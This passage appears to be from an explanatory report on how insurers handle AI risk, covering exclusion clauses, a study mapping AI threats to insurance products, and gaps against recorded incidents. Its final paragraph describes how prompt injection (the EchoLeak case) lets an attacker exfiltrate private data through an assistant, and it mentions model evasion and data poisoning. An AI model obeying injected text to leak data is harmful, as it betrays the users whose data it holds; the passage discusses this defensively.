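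It is hard to say how many customers the exclusions affect. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but says not all have put them into use. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer filing in 40 states would presumably account for 40 records, and a form in force with a regulator may not be attached to any policy. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

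Lam defends AI exclusions because underwriters who can't limit an unfamiliar risk may refuse to cover the customer at all. Phillips objects that broad wording lets an insurer contest a claim just because somebody used an AI tool, even if human error caused most of the damage. He also objects to policies that don't mention AI, because the customer learns what they cover only after a loss. Insurance Journal found no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions.

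### What the specialist policies claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these and excluded it in 91. The other 127 were unclear.

So insurers are only partly retreating from AI risk. Public material described nine products as covering attacks that evade a model, as the game text did with Cylance, and eight as covering data poisoning. But that material was often marketing, and the researchers call the share of claimed cover an upper bound. They expect a count based on actual contracts to be much lower. The amounts on offer are also limited. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times, which is plenty for most firms but small compared with the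 potential liabilities of a large AI developer.

Insurance cover doesn't follow observed harm closely either. In a follow-up, Leung and colleagues matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Drift is gradual and seldom makes the news, so the database may have missed cases of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents.

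The study rates drift and invented answers as fully insurable, partly because several insurers quote prices for them. Those quotes show that the insurers are willing to take the risk, but without claims data nobody can tell whether the prices are right. The Geneva Association is more doubtful about generative AI and thinks narrow systems that predict or classify are easier to insure. If it is right, the bank should find cover more easily for its fraud model than for its email assistant.

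Leung and colleagues recommend addressing the weakness behind EchoLeak by changing the system before buying insurance. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an assistant that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of those abilities prevents this kind of theft. They found no insurance product that explicitly covered or excluded this combination, and they want insurers to check for it before quoting a price.
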